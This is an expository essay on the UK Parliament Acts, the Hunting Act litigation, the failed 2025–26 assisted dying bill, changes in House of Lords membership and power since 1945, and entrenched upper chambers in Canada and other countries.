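3. The 1911 Act does not say so. The monarch and the Commons therefore had no power to relax the conditions in 1949, and the Hunting Act, which met only the relaxed conditions, fell too.

As a fallback, the challengers argued that even if the Commons could make small changes to the conditions, halving the delay was not a small change.

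The argument would be a good one if Acts passed under the 1911 procedure were delegated legislation, but the judges held that they were not. Under section 2 of the 1911 Act, a bill that meets the conditions shall "become an Act of Parliament", which ministers' regulations never do. Lord Bingham, who gave the leading opinion, thought the purpose in 1911 had been to restrict the Lords, not to delegate a limited power to the Commons. On this view Parliament had created a second way of making ordinary Acts, and an ordinary Act can amend any other, including the 1911 Act itself.

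Lord Goodhart had made the same point in a 2001 debate, using the Act of Settlement of 1700 as his example. Parliament decided in that Act who would inherit the Crown, and nobody thinks that laws are second-class because the monarch who assents to them owes the throne to a statute. He added that the Welsh Church Act 1914, passed without the Lords' consent, had removed the Welsh bishops from the House. If the challengers' broader claims were right, those bishops were still entitled to their seats.

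The history also went against the challengers. When the Commons debated the plan in April 1910, members proposed exempting bills that affected "the constitution or powers of the House of Lords", and large majorities voted this down. A year later H. H. Asquith refused a similar amendment because he did not want to restrict "the liberty of a future House of Commons". A peer then moved one in the Lords, explaining that it would prevent the Act from being used to shorten the two-year delay, but withdrew it. Both houses therefore passed the Act after seeing that it could be used to amend itself.

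The peers had come closer to getting this protection than those votes suggest. In private talks between the party leaders in 1910, the Liberals were willing to exempt the law that would put any agreement into effect. The Conservatives also wanted to exempt Home Rule, the Liberals refused, and the talks broke down. The Lords lost a clause like section 7A partly because their leaders held out for the Home Rule exemption.

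### Prolonging a Parliament in two steps

The ruling cast doubt on the one important veto the Lords still had, over bills to prolong a Parliament. If the Commons can amend the Act alone, it might pass one bill to delete the exception for such bills and a second to postpone the election. The first bill would not itself prolong a Parliament, so on a literal reading the exception would not cover it. Each bill would take 13 months, so a government could pass both within a five-year term.

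The judges split on this. Lord Bingham applied his reasoning here too and saw no basis for requiring the Lords' consent to amend the exception. Lord Nicholls argued that a ban on doing something in one step implies a ban on doing it in two, since otherwise the ban would be worthless. Most of the judges who dealt with the point agreed with him. But the hunting case did not depend on it, so their remarks do not bind later courts.

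Lord Nicholls's view seems the better reading of what Parliament wanted in 1911. It resembles Justice Schreiner's lone dissent in South Africa in 1956, when he refused to let a government get round a two-thirds rule by first changing the Senate. It also has the same weakness, because the protection depends on judges being willing to read it into the law. A case might never reach them, because the Act bars courts from questioning the Speaker's certificate. The constitutional lawyer O. Hood Phillips argued that a court could still intervene if the Speaker had misread the Act, but nobody challenged the certificates in the hunting case.

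The judges' reservation covers only the length of a Parliament. The Court of Appeal had suggested that the Commons could make modest changes to the 1911 Act but not fundamental ones, and Lord Bingham found nothing in the Act to support the distinction. On his reasoning, the Commons could use the 13-month procedure to cut the delay to a few weeks. The Lords therefore keep their delaying power only as long as no government is willing to wait 13 months to remove it. No government has tried since 1949, probably because ministers can usually tolerate a 13-month delay and would rather use the parliamentary time for other bills.

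The Wakeham Commission recommended closing this gap by adding the words "to amend this Act or" to the exception in section 2, so that the Act could not be used to amend itself. The government's white paper of 2001 proposed no change. In the same year Lord Donaldson, a retired senior judge, got a bill through the Lords that would have confirmed the 1949 Act as valid and, in return, prevented the Commons from changing the Parliament Acts or the powers of the Lords on its own. The bill fell when Parliament was dissolved for the 2001 election. Donaldson had predicted that the courts would strike down the next Act passed on the 1949 timetable, and thought the hunting bill was the most likely case. The Hunting Act was challenged, but the courts upheld it.

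Lord Williams of Mostyn, the Attorney General, made the serious objection that Lord Donaldson's bill would let the Lords block an elected government's plans to reform them, however many elections the government won. Double entrenchment usually has this drawback, and New South Wales avoided the worst of it by giving voters the last word. Neither the Wakeham wording nor Lord Donaldson's bill included a referendum, so both would have given the Lords a permanent veto. Protecting only the ban on longer Parliaments would have had a much smaller drawback, and even Lord Goodhart, who opposed the bill, admitted there was a strong argument for this narrower protection.

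### Seven Acts and three late agreements

Only seven bills have become law without the Lords' consent, by UK Parliament's count, leaving aside money bills.

| Act | Government | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Government of Ireland Act 1914 | Liberal | Provided for Home Rule, but never took effect |
| Welsh Church Act 1914 | Liberal | Ended the Church of England's official status in Wales |
| Parliament Act 1949 | Labour | Halved the Lords' delay |
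| War Crimes Act 1991 | Conservative | Let British courts try people for certain Second World War crimes |
| European Parliamentary Elections Act 1999 | Labour | Introduced party lists for European elections |
| Sexual Offences (Amendment) Act 2000 | Labour | Lowered the age of consent for gay men |
| Hunting Act 2004 | Labour | Banned most hunting with dogs |

The Lords agreed to three more bills after the government reintroduced them in a second session: the Temperance (Scotland) Bill of 1913, the Trade Union and Labour Relations Bill of 1975–76 and the Aircraft and Shipbuilding Industries Bill of 1976–77. Liberal or Labour governments were in office for nine of the ten bills, which fits the long Conservative dominance of the Lords.

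The count of ten disputes in over a century understates the Acts' influence, because it includes only the cases where neither side gave way in the first session. Peers who know that the Commons can override them have little reason to hold out. The Hansard Society says that they often back down for this reason, though nobody can estimate how often. The Lords accepted the steel bill on terms, for example, and it appears in neither list.

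The prospect of using the Parliament Acts also puts pressure on governments. A minister who wants a bill this year may accept an amendment rather than wait 13 months and spend Commons time passing the same text again. In 2004 a working group of Labour peers wrote that the possible use of the Acts threatened governments with enough inconvenience to make them take the second chamber seriously. How much a minister concedes depends on how urgent the bill is and how near the election is. The number of defeats that governments accept would be a better guide to the Lords' influence than a list of Acts passed without the Lords' consent, because the list leaves out these concessions.

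"Suggested amendments", the part of the procedure that lets MPs offer the Lords a compromise without changing the bill, have clearly failed. England and Fox (2026), in *The assisted dying bill*, find that MPs have debated them only four times and formally proposed them twice, and that the Lords have never accepted one.

### The assisted dying bill

The newest dispute involved the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill, which Labour backbencher Kim Leadbeater introduced in 2024 as a private member's bill, meaning one from an MP who is not a minister. It would have let adults in England and Wales with less than six months to live ask for help to end their lives, if two doctors and an expert panel approved. The government stayed neutral and MPs voted according to conscience. They approved the principle in November 2024 with a majority of 55 and passed the bill in June 2025 by 314 votes to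 291, a majority of 23, as Public Law for Everyone's *Would it be constitutionally improper for the House of Lords to block* (2025) reported.

Peers then proposed more than 1,200 amendments, the most for any legislation in 20 years according to Botsford's *Rule of law* (2026). They had agreed to three when time ran out on 24 April 2026, a few days before the session ended, and the bill fell.

Blackburn's *UK House of Lords accused of 'obstructionism'* (2026) reports that Lord Falconer, who sponsored the assisted dying bill in the Lords, blamed "pure obstructionism by a small number" of peers. More than 200 lawmakers signed a letter making the same charge. Some of the bill's opponents had earlier warned peers against blocking it. In December 2025 Baroness Butler-Sloss, who disliked the bill, told the House that it should scrutinise and improve the bill but had to get it to third reading, the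 final vote. *Blocking Assisted Dying Bill poses 'danger to the reputation'* (2025), by the campaign group My Death, My Decision, describes a letter in which three senior MPs who opposed assisted dying warned peers that the Lords could lose their democratic legitimacy by holding up the bill.

The peers defended themselves by arguing that the bill was bad. Eaton (2026), in *The Lords should not be blamed*, wrote that the House had exposed weak safeguards, for example for people with mental disorders or learning disabilities, and had kept a flawed bill from becoming law. Grey-Thompson, in *Scrutiny is not obstruction*, said that she did not oppose assisted dying in principle and that the question was whether this bill was safe. Lord Harper said on a Hansard Society podcast that such a large and complex measure should have been a government bill, with full consultation before it reached Parliament.

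The defence also had constitutional backing. The Lords' Constitution Committee had concluded in September 2025 that the House could properly amend or reject the bill, as Care Not Killing noted in *The right to throw out this bill*. The group, which campaigns against assisted dying, added that it was wrong to speak of "blocking" given the Parliament Acts. The Salisbury convention, by which the Lords do not vote down bills promised in the governing party's manifesto, did not apply to a private member's bill.

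This is a good answer to people who think an unelected house had no business resisting the bill, but a weaker answer to criticism of how the peers resisted it. The committee had spoken of a House that voted to amend or reject. The peers hardly amended the bill and never held a final vote on it. A defeat at second or third reading would have been rare, since by September 2025 the Lords had not rejected any bill that way for 18 years. The peers responsible would also have had to answer for it. Lord Harper's complaint explains part of what happened, because a private member's bill gets little time, but the shortage of time also made the bill easy to talk out.

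The Parliament Acts were less of a safeguard than Care Not Killing implied. The Lords' failure to finish a bill counts as rejection, so the first condition for an override was met. But the Commons had never used the procedure for a private member's bill, and a backbench MP cannot set aside the time for one. England and Fox argued that the government would have a constitutional duty to provide that time, even while staying neutral on the policy. Backbenchers had twice tried and failed to bring back an identical private member's bill, once on a referendum on EU membership and once on hunting trophy imports.

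The procedure also meant that supporters could force through only a bill that matched the June 2025 text, even where they agreed with critics that it could be better. The Commons could suggest changes to the Lords, but if the Lords again failed to finish, the old text would become law without those changes. Macdonald (2026) reported in *Why assisted dying bill is returning to Parliament* that when Lauren Edwards, another Labour MP, brought back an almost identical bill, Ashley Dalton, a Labour MP with incurable cancer, criticised it for being so little changed. Dalton said she objected to the bill, not to the idea of assisted dying.

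On 11 September 2026 the Commons rejected the bill by 286 votes to 270, according to the Associated Press's *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026). Opponents had five fewer votes than in June 2025 and supporters had 44 fewer, so the bill lost because support shrank. Some MPs changed sides, including Janet Daby, who said she had never been entirely comfortable with her earlier vote and had had nightmares about it. Others did not vote. Keir Starmer, who had supported the bill as prime minister, had left Parliament, and his successor, Andy Burnham, abstained to avoid influencing the debate.

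The bill would probably be law if the Lords had passed it in the first session, although no peer cast a vote that killed it. Their delay put 15 months between two Commons votes, and the majority of 23 did not last that long. An override needs a Commons majority twice, which a government with a whipped majority of 100 can count on but the sponsors of a free vote on a matter of conscience cannot. The Commons did think again, which is close to the purpose Labour gave for a delay in 1948. Supporters of the bill can fairly reply that the second vote was no better a test of opinion than the first, because the identical-text rule had stopped them from changing the bill to answer objections raised in between.

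The session that ended in April 2026 had also run for about 21 months, so the delay would have been longer than a year. If the Commons had passed the bill again in September and the Lords had again let it run out of time, it would have become law at the end of the session, around May 2027, almost two years after MPs first passed it.

Edwards said that assisted dying would come in the end. But the procedure requires the Lords to reject a bill in two successive sessions, and the Commons vote broke the sequence. A new bill would have to start again, most likely in the 2027–28 session, and the Commons could override the Lords in the following session at the earliest. An election is due by summer 2029.

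## Who sits in the House of Lords, 1945 to 2026

The Lords' power over bills has not changed since 1949, but peers have used it very differently in different decades. In the late 1970s they defeated Labour governments about 75 times a year and then almost always gave way. In the early 2000s they defeated Labour less often but held out on many more bills. The difference came mainly from who the members were and how far they and others thought they were entitled to resist.

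### The Salisbury convention

Labour won 393 seats in the Commons in July 1945 but had only 16 peers in a House of Lords that the Conservatives dominated. In August Lord Cranborne, the Conservative leader in the Lords, told the House that it would be wrong to oppose proposals that the winning party had so recently put to the voters. Cranborne, who became Marquess of Salisbury in 1947, and Lord Addison, his Labour counterpart, worked out what is now called the Salisbury convention, under which the Lords do not vote down, or wreck with amendments, a government bill that carries out a manifesto promise.

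The convention grew out of an older Conservative doctrine. Cranborne's grandfather, the Victorian prime minister Lord Salisbury, had argued that peers could refuse a major bill until an election showed what voters thought of it, and the peers of 1909 gave much the same reason for rejecting the budget. That reason no longer applied if the winning party had promised the bill at the election. The convention left the Lords free to oppose other bills.

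This convention let the Conservatives keep their majority in the Lords without a repeat of 1911, though it did not stop Labour in 1949 from halving the time the Lords could delay bills. No court enforces the convention, and manifestos are often vague. These weaknesses hardly mattered for decades because, as Russell notes, peers rarely rejected any government bill outright, whether or not it had been in a manifesto.

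### Life peers

Until 1958 almost every new member, apart from bishops and senior judges, received a title that would pass to an heir. Many Labour supporters did not want one, and few of the existing peers took part in the House's work. Harold Macmillan's Conservative government responded with the Life Peerages Act 1958, which let the Crown, on the prime minister's advice, give people a seat for life only. It also admitted women for the first time. Russell thinks the Act in effect saved the House from oblivion.

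Life peers made the House busier and more expert, but the hereditary members stayed and the Conservatives kept their lead. Among active peers in 1975–76 there were 292 Conservatives, 149 Labour members and 30 Liberals. The Labour government lost 126 of the 146 votes held in the Lords that session. In 1981–82, Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government lost seven of 146, according to official figures in Hansard (1995).

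Few of Labour's defeats in the Lords lasted. In the three years from October 1974 the Commons rejected more than 400 Lords amendments, and the Lords almost always gave way. Ministers of the time told Russell that they had given the Lords little thought, and one remembered it as no more than "a nuisance".

### The removal of most hereditary peers

Labour returned to power in 1997 after promising to end the right of hereditary peers to sit and vote. The manifesto, which Russell (2003) quotes in *A Second Chamber for a Modern Democracy*, called this a first stage of reform that did not depend on any later one. It also said that the legislative powers of the Lords would "remain unaltered" and that no party should seek a majority there.

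Labour's motives were partly political, as just before the reform 301 of the 640 hereditary peers who had registered to attend were Conservatives and 19 were Labour. The Commons passed the bill by 340 votes to 132 in March 1999. The Lords resisted until ministers accepted a compromise by Lord Weatherill, a former Speaker, that let 92 hereditary peers stay until the second stage of reform. According to UK Parliament, the House of Lords Act 1999 cut the membership from 1,330 to 669.

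Conservatives predicted that the reformed House would be a "pliant, supplicant body". The political scientist Matthew Flinders reached a similar conclusion from Lijphart's theory. Removing hundreds of Conservative aristocrats made the Lords more like the Commons, so Flinders lowered Britain's score for bicameral strength from 2.5 to 1.75. Baroness Jay, the Labour leader in the Lords, said the change would make the House more legitimate, and a few scholars expected it to become bolder.

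### What peers did after 1999

When the Lords defeat the government on a bill, the Commons can reject the change and send the bill back. The peers then either drop the point or insist on it, and the bill can go back and forth several times, a process known as ping-pong. Russell counted the defeats, which show that peers were willing to ask MPs to reconsider, and the insistences, which show that they were willing to hold out after MPs had refused.

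| Parliament | Government | Defeats per year | Bills on which the Lords insisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–79 | Labour | 75 | 4 |
| 1979–83 | Conservative | 11 | 0 |
| 1983–87 | Conservative | 15 | 1 |
| 1987–92 | Conservative | 15 | 1 |
| 1992–97 | Conservative | 12 | 1 |
| 1997–2001 | Labour | 27 before the reform, 24 after | 5 |
| 2001–05 | Labour | 63 | 17 |
| 2005–07 | Labour | 43 | 11 |

The defeats alone do not show that the reform strengthened the Lords, because the old House defeated Labour even more often in the 1970s. Better evidence comes from how often peers insisted on their amendments after the Commons had rejected them. They did so on 28 bills in the six years from 2001, compared with four in the whole 1974–79 Parliament. The Prevention of Terrorism Bill of 2005 went through four rounds between the two Houses and kept Parliament sitting for 32 hours.

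Many of the government's defeats in the Lords had a lasting effect on policy. Russell and a colleague followed 274 separate defeats between 1999 and 2006, counting each dispute once however many times the bill passed between the Houses. The government rejected 42 per cent outright, made very minor concessions on 17 per cent, and accepted the Lords' position wholly or largely on 40 per cent, or 110 defeats. The Lords did better on major policies than on minor ones. They twice blocked bills to restrict trial by jury, and in 2008 ministers dropped a plan to hold terrorist suspects for 42 days without charge after the Lords rejected it.

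Such victories often depended on rebel MPs, who had a second chance to change a bill when the Lords held it up. The 42-day plan had passed the Commons by only nine votes, and when ministers tried to overturn a Lords amendment on religious hatred, the Commons defeated them. In 2003 Frank Dobson, a former Labour health secretary, wrote to peers asking them to vote against his own party's hospital reforms.

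In Russell's 2007 survey, 86 per cent of peers thought their confidence to demand policy changes had grown since the reform, and 76 per cent thought the House had become more legitimate. Peers had an interest in saying so, but 57 per cent of MPs had also thought the House more legitimate in 2004. This view was most common among Labour MPs, whose party had carried out the reform.

Russell's evidence about how ministers behaved is more mixed. They began to write a "Lords Handling Strategy" for each bill, which set out the likely objections and sometimes the concessions to keep in reserve for the Lords. This differs from the 1970s, but the practice started after the 1997 election, before the reform removed most hereditary peers, so the reform cannot have caused it.

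### Party balance or confidence?

The 1999 Act changed both the party balance and the standing of the House, and left no party with a majority. In October 2008 there were 213 Labour peers, 201 Conservatives, 74 Liberal Democrats and 203 independent crossbenchers. If everyone in the three parties voted, the Conservatives alone would lose to Labour, but with the Liberal Democrats they would win by 275 to 213. Crossbenchers voted less often and did not vote as a bloc. Of the Labour government's 283 defeats between 1999 and 2005, only 12 happened when the Liberal Democrats sided with it. Over a longer period, the Liberal Democrats were decisive in 419 of 458 Labour defeats, according to Progressive Britain's review *The contemporary House of Lords* (2013).

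The change in party numbers cannot explain why the Lords resisted Labour more firmly after 1999. Before then, the Conservatives could have beaten Labour on almost any vote without help, but afterwards they needed partners. Yet when peers did defeat a Labour government, they held out for longer. A more likely reason is that they had become more confident, probably in part because of the new party balance. A Conservative majority that had inherited its seats could expect an outcry if it defied the Commons, whereas an alliance of parties could defend doing so more easily in a House whose balance was closer to the national vote.

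Other causes played a part. Tony Blair's government had a large Commons majority and some very controversial bills, and peers may have felt that MPs were not checking it. The old House had already insisted four times on changes to a bill about European elections in 1998. The timing also weakens the case for the reform as the cause, because defeats were no more frequent just after it than just before, and rose only after the 2001 election. Russell's figures for 1999–2001 cover little more than one session, so they may be weak evidence. But the rise also coincided with the anti-terrorism laws that followed September 2001, and the figures are not enough to separate the effect of those laws from that of the reform.

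In an article accepted in early 2009, Russell predicted that Conservative governments would no longer have as easy a time in the Lords as they had in the 1980s, because Labour and the Liberal Democrats could combine against them. From 2010 to 2015 the Liberal Democrats were in coalition with the Conservatives, and the government lost only about 100 votes in the Lords in five years. The losses grew once the Conservatives governed alone. Boris Johnson's government lost 114 votes in the 2019–21 session, by PoliticsHome's count, and 128 in 2021–22, which Anderson (2022), in *Examining last session’s record-breaking number of government defeats*, called unprecedented. Thatcher's governments never lost more than 22 in a session.

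The change in membership is the best explanation for the large gap in government defeats between Thatcher and Johnson. Thatcher's programme was also contentious, but the old House let nearly all of it through. Anderson blames Johnson's defeats on his contentious programme and unwillingness to compromise, and both probably added to the total. In January 2022 the government lost 14 votes in one day on a policing bill, after it had added new criminal offences that the Commons had never debated.

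Government defeats in the Lords still do not always change the law. In April 2024 the Lords held out for several rounds over the bill to send asylum seekers to Rwanda, then gave way, as the Electoral Reform Society's *What happens when the Lords defeat the Government?* recounts. Russell's figure of 40 per cent covers a Labour government with restless backbenchers, and may be too high for other periods.

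The old conventions weakened but survived. In the 2007 survey, two-thirds of peers still thought the House should not block government bills at second reading, but only 41 per cent thought so for third reading. Liberal Democrats were the most impatient with them. Their leader in the Lords, Lord McNally, called the Salisbury convention "the last refuge of legislative scoundrels" because it dated from a time when one party controlled the House.

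### Ministers' regulations and the 2015 tax credits vote

The Parliament Acts apply only to public bills, so the Commons has no procedure for overriding the Lords on delegated legislation, the regulations that ministers make under existing Acts. Much of the law in Britain is made this way. The Act that grants the power sets out whether a regulation needs approval from both houses or takes effect unless one house objects. Neither house can normally amend regulations.

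The Lords can veto most delegated legislation outright, although they can only delay most of the Acts that authorise it. They used this veto once in the twentieth century, in 1968. Lord Strathclyde, the Conservative leader in the Lords, declared this restraint "dead" in December 1999, but the House rejected only two measures in the next eight years, on elections for London's mayor and on a large casino in Manchester. The Conservatives did not want to set a precedent that Labour could later use against them. In Russell's 2007 survey, only 23 per cent of peers, and 5 per cent of Liberal Democrat peers, thought the House should never block delegated legislation.

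The most serious clash came over tax credits, which topped up the incomes of low-paid workers and families with children. In 2015 George Osborne, the Conservative chancellor, wanted the payments to start shrinking at an income of £3,850 a year instead of £6,420, and to shrink faster as income rose. About three million working families stood to lose an average of roughly £1,000 a year. The Tax Credits Act 2002 let ministers do this by regulation if both houses approved, and the Commons approved the change in September.

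On 26 October the Lords voted by 310 to 99 against a Liberal Democrat motion to block the regulations outright. They then voted by 307 to 277 to withhold approval until ministers had responded to an analysis of the losses, and by 289 to 272 to withhold it until there was a plan to compensate the families for at least three years. Supporters described these two votes as requests for delay, although the regulations could not take effect without the Lords' approval.

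Ministers said that the peers had broken the convention that the Commons decides on tax and spending, the same charge made against the Lords in 1909. Defenders of the vote replied that Parliament had given both houses a vote on these regulations and that the Conservative manifesto had not mentioned the cut. Ministers could have put the cut in a bill, which the Lords could have delayed for only a month if the Speaker had certified it as a money bill. Ministers instead used regulations, which allowed only one short debate and no amendments but which the Lords could veto.

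Osborne abandoned the cut in November. The prime minister, David Cameron, asked Lord Strathclyde, who had once declared the convention dead, to review the Lords' powers. In December Strathclyde recommended a law that would let the Lords ask the Commons to reconsider a regulation, but MPs could then approve it alone. The Parliament Act 1911 had limited the Lords' power over bills in roughly the same way, but with a much longer delay. Committees in both houses criticised the plan, and in November 2016 Theresa May's government said it would not legislate for the time being.

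The veto therefore survived, probably because peers seldom use it. A chamber that can only accept or reject a regulation will usually accept it, and a minister who loses can present a slightly different version soon afterwards. The two successful motions in 2015 passed because they set conditions instead of rejecting the regulation outright, and because some Conservative MPs also disliked the cut.

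### The 2026 Act and the power to appoint

The second stage of reform that Labour had promised in 1997 never came, so the 92 hereditary seats lasted for another 26 years. Keir Starmer's government, elected in 2024, set out to remove them. Conservative peers outnumbered Labour's, as Croft (2026) pointed out in *Can Starmer stop the Tory dinosaurs blocking the House of Lords?*, and by January 2026 the government had lost 111 votes in the Lords in a session that still had months to run, according to the newspaper report *Lords at War*. That is about 74 defeats a year, almost the same rate as in the 1970s.

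This time the peers did not give way. The Salisbury convention shielded the Employment Rights Bill from outright rejection because it carried out a manifesto promise, but the peers insisted on amending it, and ministers dropped their plan to protect workers from unfair dismissal from the first day of a job. After that concession, the Lords still sent the bill back to the Commons for a fourth time over a related change. Nation.Cymru's *UK Government blame hereditary peers for workers’ rights vote loss in Lords* (2025) reported that the business minister, Chris Bryant, held Conservative hereditary peers responsible.

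The House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026 ended the remaining hereditary seats. The hereditary peers left when the session ended in April, so they could still vote on 20 April, when the Lords defeated the government by 259 votes to 180 over a schools bill. Their departure reduces the Conservative lead but will not end Labour's defeats. Conservatives held roughly half of the 92 hereditary seats, so the government would still have lost the April vote without those Conservative peers.

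All members now enter by appointment, apart from the 26 bishops. Horne (2026) reports in *The Challenge of Lords Reform* that Starmer's government created 148 life peers. Not all were Labour members, but a prime minister without a majority in the Lords always has a reason to add supporters. No law limits the number. A committee that the Lord Speaker set up in 2016 proposed appointing one new member for every two who left until the House had shrunk to 600, but prime ministers have ignored the idea. A commission checks whether nominees are suitable, but the prime minister can reject its advice, as Johnson did when he gave a seat to Peter Cruddas, a Conservative donor.

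The main result of the 1999 reform was a House that no party controls, which is largely why it has been effective. But the law does not limit the number of peers, so this lasts only while prime ministers choose not to appoint a majority. The peers of 1911 gave way to the threat of such appointments. New South Wales ended swamping, the appointment of extra members to win votes, by fixing the size of its upper house, but British law still has no similar rule.

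Labour's 2024 manifesto also promised a retirement age of 80, a minimum level of participation and a better appointments process. The 2026 Act did not include the retirement age, which could have removed a large part of the House, since the Lords Library estimated that 301 life peers would be 80 or over by the end of the Parliament. *A Constitutional Reform Report Card* (Wallace, 2026) gave the government a C- for reforming Parliament.

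### Burnham's senate

Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor, wants to go further. In June, as a candidate for the Labour leadership, he called for a smaller House and a "Senate of Regions and Nations" to replace it, Mahmood (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham says he won’t hold back on early changes*. He said it was "quite scandalous" that half of the national legislature was unelected. A commission that Starmer created in opposition proposed a similar chamber, but Labour left most of that proposal out of its manifesto.

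As of early December 2026, the government does not seem to have produced a formal plan for the senate. Its paper "Rewiring the state" deals with moving power to the English regions. According to the House of Lords Library's *Debate on proposals for a written constitution* (2026), Burnham has since said that this programme strengthens the case for a written constitution. Such a constitution could matter as much to a new senate as how its members are elected, because if an ordinary Act created the senate, a later one could weaken or abolish it. Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge, objects to a written constitution partly because it would entrench its basic rules, but entrenchment would help a senate that needed protection.

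The most specific proposal before Parliament in the autumn was a private member's bill from Baroness Smith of Llanfaes, a member of the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru and, at 30, the youngest peer. It would require ministers to consult within six months on replacing the Lords and to respond within another six. Opher (2026), a Labour MP, supports the bill in *Reform of the House of Lords is long overdue* and hopes that the national commission on electoral reform the government has announced will lead to a wider review of Parliament. The bill sets no date for an election and does not say what powers a new chamber would have.

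### Would election make the chamber stronger?

The Electoral Reform Society's *Unfinished Business* argues that an elected chamber would strengthen Parliament against an unusually powerful government. The record since 1999 supports this. If removing most hereditary peers made the House bolder, even though the public still elected none of its members, electing them should have a larger effect. Russell expected a chamber elected by proportional representation to be bolder still, because no party would be likely to control it, as in New South Wales.

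Electing members would also make them accountable. Opher complains that a handful of peers can talk out a bill, as they did with assisted dying, and that only convention discourages them. Voters could punish elected members for this, though US senators obstruct bills too.

Horne, who worked as a lawyer for committees of both houses, thinks electing the Lords would damage what they do best. Peers have no constituents or election campaigns, so they have time for detailed work on bills. Many crossbenchers are experts who would never stand for office, and members of different parties cooperate more easily than MPs do. Horne doubts the public wants more salaried politicians. He would prefer a legal limit on the size of the House and an appointments commission that could block unsuitable nominees.

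The chamber would lose expertise, but the effect on its power is easy to overstate. Russell found that crossbenchers seldom decided votes, so their influence comes mainly through argument and committee work. A mixed chamber could keep some crossbenchers. The coalition's 2012 bill would have had 80 per cent of members elected for single 15-year terms. The Commons approved the bill in principle by 462 votes to 124, but 91 Conservatives voted against it, and the government dropped it that summer.

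Many of those opponents feared that an elected upper chamber would challenge the Commons, a version of Asquith's objection of 1911. The fear is reasonable, since the conventions that restrain the Lords rest on the view that unelected members should give way, and elected senators could fairly claim a mandate. The Commons would still have the Parliament Acts, and MPs could use them to cut the senate's delaying power unless a new law closed the gap that the hunting case exposed.

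## Written protections tested in Canada, Germany, Belgium and Italy, 1982 to 2026

Canada, Germany, Belgium and Italy already have the kind of entrenched rules that a British senate would need, but their upper chambers have fared very differently. Canada's Senate has kept its veto over ordinary bills. The German Bundesrat bargained away part of its veto, and the Belgian Senate has lost almost all its powers. Italian voters rejected a plan to weaken their Senate in much the same way. The results differ mainly because each constitution gives different people the power to block changes.

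### How rare a full veto is

Russell's survey counted 76 upper chambers in October 2011. Voters or other elected bodies chose all or most members in 56, and Russell could classify the powers of 52. Twenty-two had an absolute veto, and nine took disputes with the lower house to a joint sitting. The lower house could override the upper one by a special majority, usually two-thirds, in seven countries, by an absolute majority in seven more and by a simple majority in six. Ethiopia's upper chamber had no clear role in ordinary legislation.

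Russell had reservations about three of the six absolute vetoes in parliamentary systems. The Dutch upper house can reject bills but not amend them, information on Zimbabwe was limited, and the Bundesrat's veto covers only some bills. The other three were in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Switzerland and Italy. Belgium's Senate was near the bottom of the scale because it could propose amendments within 60 days but could not reject a bill. Canada's Senate also has an absolute veto, but Russell left it out of this comparison because its members are unelected.

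The figure of 22 overstates the importance of these vetoes. Coakley found that the share of parliaments with two houses fell from 59 per cent in 1961 to 33 per cent in 1996, and that 25 countries then adopted a second chamber around the turn of the century, most of them countries without established liberal democracy. Several of Russell's 22, including those of Algeria, Kazakhstan and Rwanda, are in this group, and a veto matters little where one leader or party controls both houses.

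### Canada gives the provinces the right to refuse

Canada's Senate has 105 members. The Governor General appoints them on the prime minister's advice, and they serve until age 75. The founders of 1867 gave each region the same number of seats regardless of population, so that regions which became minorities would still be heard. They gave the Senate almost the same formal powers as the House of Commons, and relied on its unelected status to keep it from using those powers too often.

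Until 1982 only the British Parliament could amend Canada's main constitutional text, and it acted on a joint request from the Canadian Senate and Commons, so the Senate could refuse to join a request. In 1978 the federal government tried to change the Senate by ordinary law. Its bill would have replaced the Senate's veto with a power of delay and let the Commons and the provincial legislatures choose senators. The bill did not pass, and in 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the Canadian Parliament could not alter the Senate's essential features alone.

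The amending rules of 1982, printed in the Government of Canada's *The Constitution Acts 1867 to 1982*, moved the power to block constitutional amendments from the Senate to the provinces. The most important rule requires the consent of at least seven of the ten provinces, which together must have at least half the population of all the provinces. Any four provinces can therefore block a change, and so can Ontario and Quebec together, which have about 60 per cent of the population.

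The table gives the rule for each kind of change to the Senate. The rules for powers, selection and seats are in the constitutional text, and the Supreme Court supplied the others in 2014.

| Change | Consent needed | What the Senate can do |
|---|---|---|
| Abolition | Commons and all ten provinces | Delay it for 180 days |
| Powers, method of selection or seats per province | Commons and seven provinces with half the population | Delay it for 180 days |
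| Length of senators' terms | Commons and seven provinces with half the population | Delay it for 180 days |
| Rule that Quebec's senators own land | Commons and Quebec | Delay it for 180 days |
| Rule that senators be worth at least $4,000 | Parliament alone | Block it |

The Senate thus has its strongest power over the least important changes. Its power to delay the others comes from section 47 of the *Canada Act 1982* (1982), the British law that gave Canada control of its own constitution. If the Senate has not agreed to an amendment within 180 days of the Commons approving it, the Commons can approve it again without the Senate's consent. Days when Parliament is dissolved or between sessions do not count.

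For most amendments, the Senate's 180-day delay does not hold up the Commons. Under the seven-province rule, an amendment cannot take effect until a year after the first resolution in its favour, unless every province has already voted on it. If the Commons acts first, the 180 days normally run out during that year. The delay could matter more if the Commons acted late, because the whole process must finish within three years.

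The framers probably gave the Senate so little power because they expected to reform it. They could not agree on a new Senate in 1982, so they postponed the question but set the procedure for any later agreement. A Senate with an absolute veto could have blocked a reform that the Commons and the provinces both wanted. The provinces did not need the Senate's protection because they now had their own veto.

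### Why the Supreme Court stopped the advisory elections

Stephen Harper's Conservative government, which came to power in 2006, wanted an elected Senate with limited terms but did not want to negotiate with the provinces. One of its bills proposed renewable eight-year terms. Another proposed national votes to choose Senate nominees, and a third combined provincial votes with a single nine-year term. None passed, and in 2013 the government asked the Supreme Court what changes Parliament could make alone.

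The government argued that Senate elections would not change the constitution, because the Governor General would still appoint senators on the prime minister's advice and the prime minister would be free to ignore the voters. In *Reference re Senate Reform* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously rejected this argument for three reasons.

1. Senators who had won an election would have a popular mandate. They could then use their formal powers to block the Commons regularly, although the founders had made the Senate appointed in order to prevent that. The constitution has no rule for settling deadlocks between the houses, because its drafters thought appointed senators would give way. Elections would therefore change how the constitution worked, even if its words stayed the same.
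2. The amending rules cover "the method of selecting Senators", which is wider than the formal act of appointment. Holding a vote and giving the prime minister a list of winners would be part of the method.
3. The rule that lets Parliament change the Senate alone is subject to the rules that require provincial consent, so the government could not use it to avoid them.

The judges rejected the argument that prime ministers might ignore the results. The bills were meant to put elected people in the Senate, and a court could not judge a law on the assumption that it would fail. American experience supports the judges, since Oregon's pledge system had left legislators only a formal role in choosing senators. Canada's government was proposing the same kind of change, and a more loosely worded amending rule might have allowed it.

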